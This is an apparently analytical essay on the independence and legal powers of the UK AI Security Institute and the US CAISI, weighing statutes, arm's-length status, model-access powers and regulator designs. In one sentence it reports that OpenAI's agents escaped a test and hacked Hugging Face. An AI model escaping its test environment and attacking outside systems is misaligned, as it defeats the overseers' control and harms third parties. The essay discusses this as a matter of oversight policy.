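Burnham abolished the technology department in his first week as prime minister, with the stated aim of spreading science and technology policy across government. One digital policy consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. In September, three cabinet ministers admitted that some policy areas still had no department and some staff didn't know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

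AISI fared better than most of the department. It kept its name and its work, moved to a host close to the prime minister, and received more money in the October Budget. The move also separated it from some officials who had an interest in reassuring results, because AI growth and investment went to the business department. The old department had both promoted and tested AI, and Gavin Freeguard, a think tank founder quoted by Ball, listed being beholden to American technology companies among its faults.

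The separation is incomplete, however. The prime minister's office is also responsible for introducing AI across the civil service, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, serves in both that office and the business department. Cyber security policy, which AISI's tests are often relevant to, went to the culture department. AISI had no publicly visible say in these arrangements, and another prime minister could change them quickly.

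### Jade Leung's two posts

Leung left her full-time jobs at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

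This seems to give AISI influence, because the taskforce gets advice from someone who helped build the institute and knows what its tests can show. A minister who wants to ignore a warning will at least have heard it explained properly. An institute with no one in these discussions might never learn that a decision was coming.

But Leung's earlier job also shows how advising a government can draw a tester into the government's other projects. In thanking her, Narayan praised her work at AISI and her part in establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, and in securing an AI deal with Ukraine. She had been helping to promote the AI industry while also helping to run tests on it. Her new advisory post is narrower, covering security, so the conflict is smaller. She still advises a taskforce that wants AI to spread, in a post that ministers offered her.

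### The letter of 29 November

AISI's letter to Burnham is the best example of the institute telling a prime minister something uncomfortable. Besides warning about control, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, they also said they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

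Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that his intervention had come from AISI as well as from conversations with the developers and other leaders, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Few government research units have that kind of influence on a prime minister. Still, the letter was hardly a surprise, since Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and AISI had a public explainer, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, ready for the same afternoon.

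AISI did not have to defy the developers either. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and he told the MPs that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. The prime minister and at least part of the industry therefore wanted to hear roughly what AISI told them, so the letter is an easy test of AISI's influence.

Much of the letter's evidence about what happens inside developers' laboratories also came from the developers themselves. Anthropic reported that AI now leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to ai-monitor. OpenAI estimated that each of its researchers directs almost six working days of AI labour per day. AISI can test a model that a company hands over, but it can't easily measure what thousands of AI agents do on the company's computers. At the hearing, Liam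 Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on a related subject.

Publishing the letter at least let the public compare AISI's words with the prime minister's. AISI called itself "highly uncertain", and its explainer gave reasons progress might slow as well as speed up, whereas Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed the remark that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this in his own words after he finishes quoting the letter. Without the full text, many readers would have mistaken the prime minister's stronger claims for AISI's.

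Burnham then asked AISI to also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, the Prime Minister's Office announced. Ministers had been preparing this role since at least October, when Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that AISI would help to shape technical standards. The task gives AISI a chance to influence rules well beyond Britain. It also ties the institute to a diplomatic project that Burnham wants to succeed, and he may prefer standards that the American government and the developers will accept over the ones AISI's staff would have chosen.

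## Would a statute or arm's-length status make the institutes independent?

A statute could stop ministers from closing or redirecting an institute just by announcing it, and arm's-length status could keep them out of its daily decisions. Neither would require a developer to hand over a model, which takes a separate legal power. The British government once worked on such a power but now says it doesn't want one.

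### What Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. Both promises concerned the companies, so the government could have kept them by creating a regulator and leaving the institute as it was.

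Promises about the safety institute itself came a few months later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the technology department wanted a bill to make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the safety institute into an arm's-length body. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for tighter controls on advanced AI, says the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 also promised to make the safety institute a statutory body. These are different promises, and the government never introduced a bill that would have shown which it meant.

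The government repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed under Keir Starmer, the previous prime minister. Rough confirmed in October that the government had introduced no legislation of the kind promised in the manifesto. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't used it.

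### What Burnham's government has committed to

Burnham's government has not committed to a law on testing. In September Chi Onwurah, writing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Liam Byrne's committee also pressed for an answer, and Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

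At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating this, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but probably not prosecution. The argument is also irrelevant to AISI, which mostly tests models that companies train in other countries.

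In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports his critics. Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter a factory without its owner's consent, whereas AISI has experts but no right of entry.

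By the end of November the government had put most of its effort into diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The only legislation it mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before the international talks finish.

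On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for an established requirement that developers give independent researchers access to models before release, comparable to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest refusal the next day, telling the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that Britain would lose access to the models if it took a legal step.

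In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote in October that the government had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill allowing it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause is as broad as Smith believes, ministers could acquire much of the power that Reynolds argued against. But the bill's purpose suggests a narrower use. Narayan spoke of protecting essential services when he told Parliament that month that he was considering changes to the bill. A power to examine an AI product that a hospital relies on would be useful, but it wouldn't require companies to submit every frontier model before release.

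### Four designs

People who want to put AISI "on a statutory footing" may have any of four reforms in mind.

| Reform | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A statute securing the institute's existence | Ministers could no longer close it by announcement | Developers could still refuse to share a model |
| Distance from ministers | Ministers would find it harder to control appointments, research and publication | The institute would still need public money and developers' consent |
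| A power to demand models | A refusal would carry a penalty | Ministers could still direct the institute, and a foreign government could still object |
| A separate regulator advised by AISI | Somebody could act on a worrying finding | The regulator would need protection from ministers and industry too |

### Does a statute protect an institute?

A statute at least slows a government down. British ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils. Because the commission had a statutory basis, they needed an act of Parliament to abolish it, and it didn't close until March 2015. By contrast, Burnham abolished the entire technology department in his first week.

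A legislature can shut down a body by cutting off its funding, even if the statute that created it stays in force. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, leaving it with no staff, but never repealed the law. A statute would therefore protect AISI better if it came with a multi-year budget.

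The protection a statute gives also depends on its wording. South Korea has written its AI safety institute into its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. But the act permits the science minister to operate such an institute and does not require it, so the institute has a legal basis but no guarantee of survival. The act does require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

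### Distance from ministers

The Office for Budget Responsibility is a useful model for limiting ministers' control. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee, and the office has a legal duty to publish its forecasts. Under similar rules, AISI's director could publish a critical report against a prime minister's wishes and would be hard to replace. Such rules in the United States would have made it harder for the White House to remove Collin Burns after four days or to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments.

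Independence could reduce AISI's present influence, because the prime minister and the intelligence agencies might confide less in a body they couldn't direct. A legal right to government information, like the one the Office for Budget Responsibility has, could partly address this problem, but economic data are easier to share than secrets about weapons. A compromise would be to keep AISI inside government and protect only its director's appointment and its right to publish, which would also avoid moving its staff again.

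Distance from ministers would not make AISI more independent of developers, however, and could make it harder to get their cooperation. A company may cooperate partly to stay on good terms with the prime minister's office, so an institute with neither legal power nor the prime minister's backing would have less leverage.

### A power to demand models

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants statutory powers to close the gap in access to models, one of ten gaps it found in Britain's AI safety framework. It added that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee disclosure of incidents either. Onwurah has proposed barring developers that skip testing from selling their models in Britain.

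A condition on sales avoids part of the jurisdiction problem. Parliament can't control what a company trains in California, but it regularly regulates foreign products sold in Britain. Byrne made this point in reply to Reynolds, who had said that no single country could pass a law of this kind. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so British courts could summon people from all three companies.

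British law is much weaker against a company that doesn't need the British market. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 under the Online Safety Act, but the site's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Frontier developers have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, but a ban on sales has the same weakness. It would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic had no British sales of the model to lose.

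The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials a right to test. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. The office can demand access to a model on the European market, including its source code, if the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company complies, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would use them against an American developer whose government objected.

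The European example weakens Reynolds's prediction that developers would leave. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act in 2025, knowing that the enforcement powers were coming. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and companies might accept rules there that they would reject in a smaller country. The act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it shares the gap in Onwurah's proposal. The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, which gives it strong powers over developers but little independence from the politicians who run the Commission.

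Reynolds's fear of losing access is reasonable, but Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 without passing any law, so voluntary cooperation carries the same risk. OpenAI has called for legislation in Britain, which suggests that not every law would drive developers away, though the company may want a milder law than Onwurah does.

A harder objection is that compulsion would end candid cooperation. A law could specify which version of a model a developer must hand over and when, but it couldn't make an engineer volunteer a concern. The best answer is to hold the power in reserve. AISI would ask first, as it does now, and an order could come only after a developer refused. Most developers would then have little reason to behave differently, because orders would affect only those that had already stopped cooperating.

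### Should AISI be the regulator?

ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards. The experts who test models could then require developers to act on their findings. But AISI's results would become evidence in enforcement cases, so developers' lawyers would want to check every answer before an engineer gave it, and testers would have to spend time defending their methods in court.

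The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee preferred a separate regulator, with AISI as its adviser. The committee's list of ten gaps included the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Someone would have to decide what happens when AISI finds a dangerous weakness and the company wants to launch anyway, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5. The committee did not want experts to make that choice alone, and concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Its design would give AISI's findings more force, but the final decision would still be political.

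The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called in September for a new regulator with authority over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists discrimination and threats to privacy among the main risks. AISI would be a poor adviser on discrimination, because Peter Kyle ended its work on bias in 2025. The new regulator would have to find that evidence elsewhere or persuade ministers to widen AISI's programme again.

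British officials doubt that separating AISI from a regulator would be enough to keep developers talking to it. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported in December that they feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Developers would presumably assume that anything they told AISI might reach the regulator. In aviation, Britain's accident investigators are separate from the regulator, and the law also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings so that people will speak freely. A similar rule could let AISI keep developers' informal admissions confidential while still passing on its test results. This would reassure a company worried about legal consequences, but not one that wants to avoid a delayed launch.

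### The American bills

The main American proposal deals with the first of the four reforms. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes provisions on the office's name, funding and staff, but no duty on developers to submit their models. The bill would keep the office from depending entirely on a commerce secretary's goodwill. Had it already been law, it might also have prevented the administration from changing the office's name again.

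The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the office could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

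After the committee stage, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. In September 2024, the same committee approved an earlier bill by Obernolte to establish such a centre, but that bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give CAISI a legal basis, set rules on frontier model safety, and override many state AI laws. Supporters of a stronger CAISI might therefore have to give up binding state rules, which would be a bad trade if CAISI could still only ask companies for their models.

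A rival Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy, not CAISI, would run the programme. The department has long experience of secret work because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but a second testing body could leave CAISI with little to do. ControlAI instead proposes turning CAISI into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department.

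### Are developers choosing their own overseer?

Developers have supported several of these ideas, which makes some critics suspicious. In 2024, when companies were backing a permanent legal basis for the American institute, National Review published the objection that they were choosing their own overseer. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge against the plan, calling it "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

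The suspicion is most convincing when applied to a weak statute. A permanent office that tests models only by consent gives developers an official body to point to and requires little of them. The suspicion is less convincing for Amodei's plan, because a company that wanted a weak regulator would be unlikely to ask for one that could stop its training runs. A company could still gain from the plan if the rules were expensive enough to keep out smaller competitors, so the critics are right to look at who would have to comply and at what cost.

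A developer's support is a poor reason to reject a law, however, since the voluntary system already lets developers decide which institutes see their models. Critics could judge a bill better by checking whether the overseer can refuse a company's terms, publish without its approval and hire enough people to run the tests. The last check matters because a developer that wanted a weak overseer could support Obernolte's bill without trying to raise its $20 million limit or its hiring cap.
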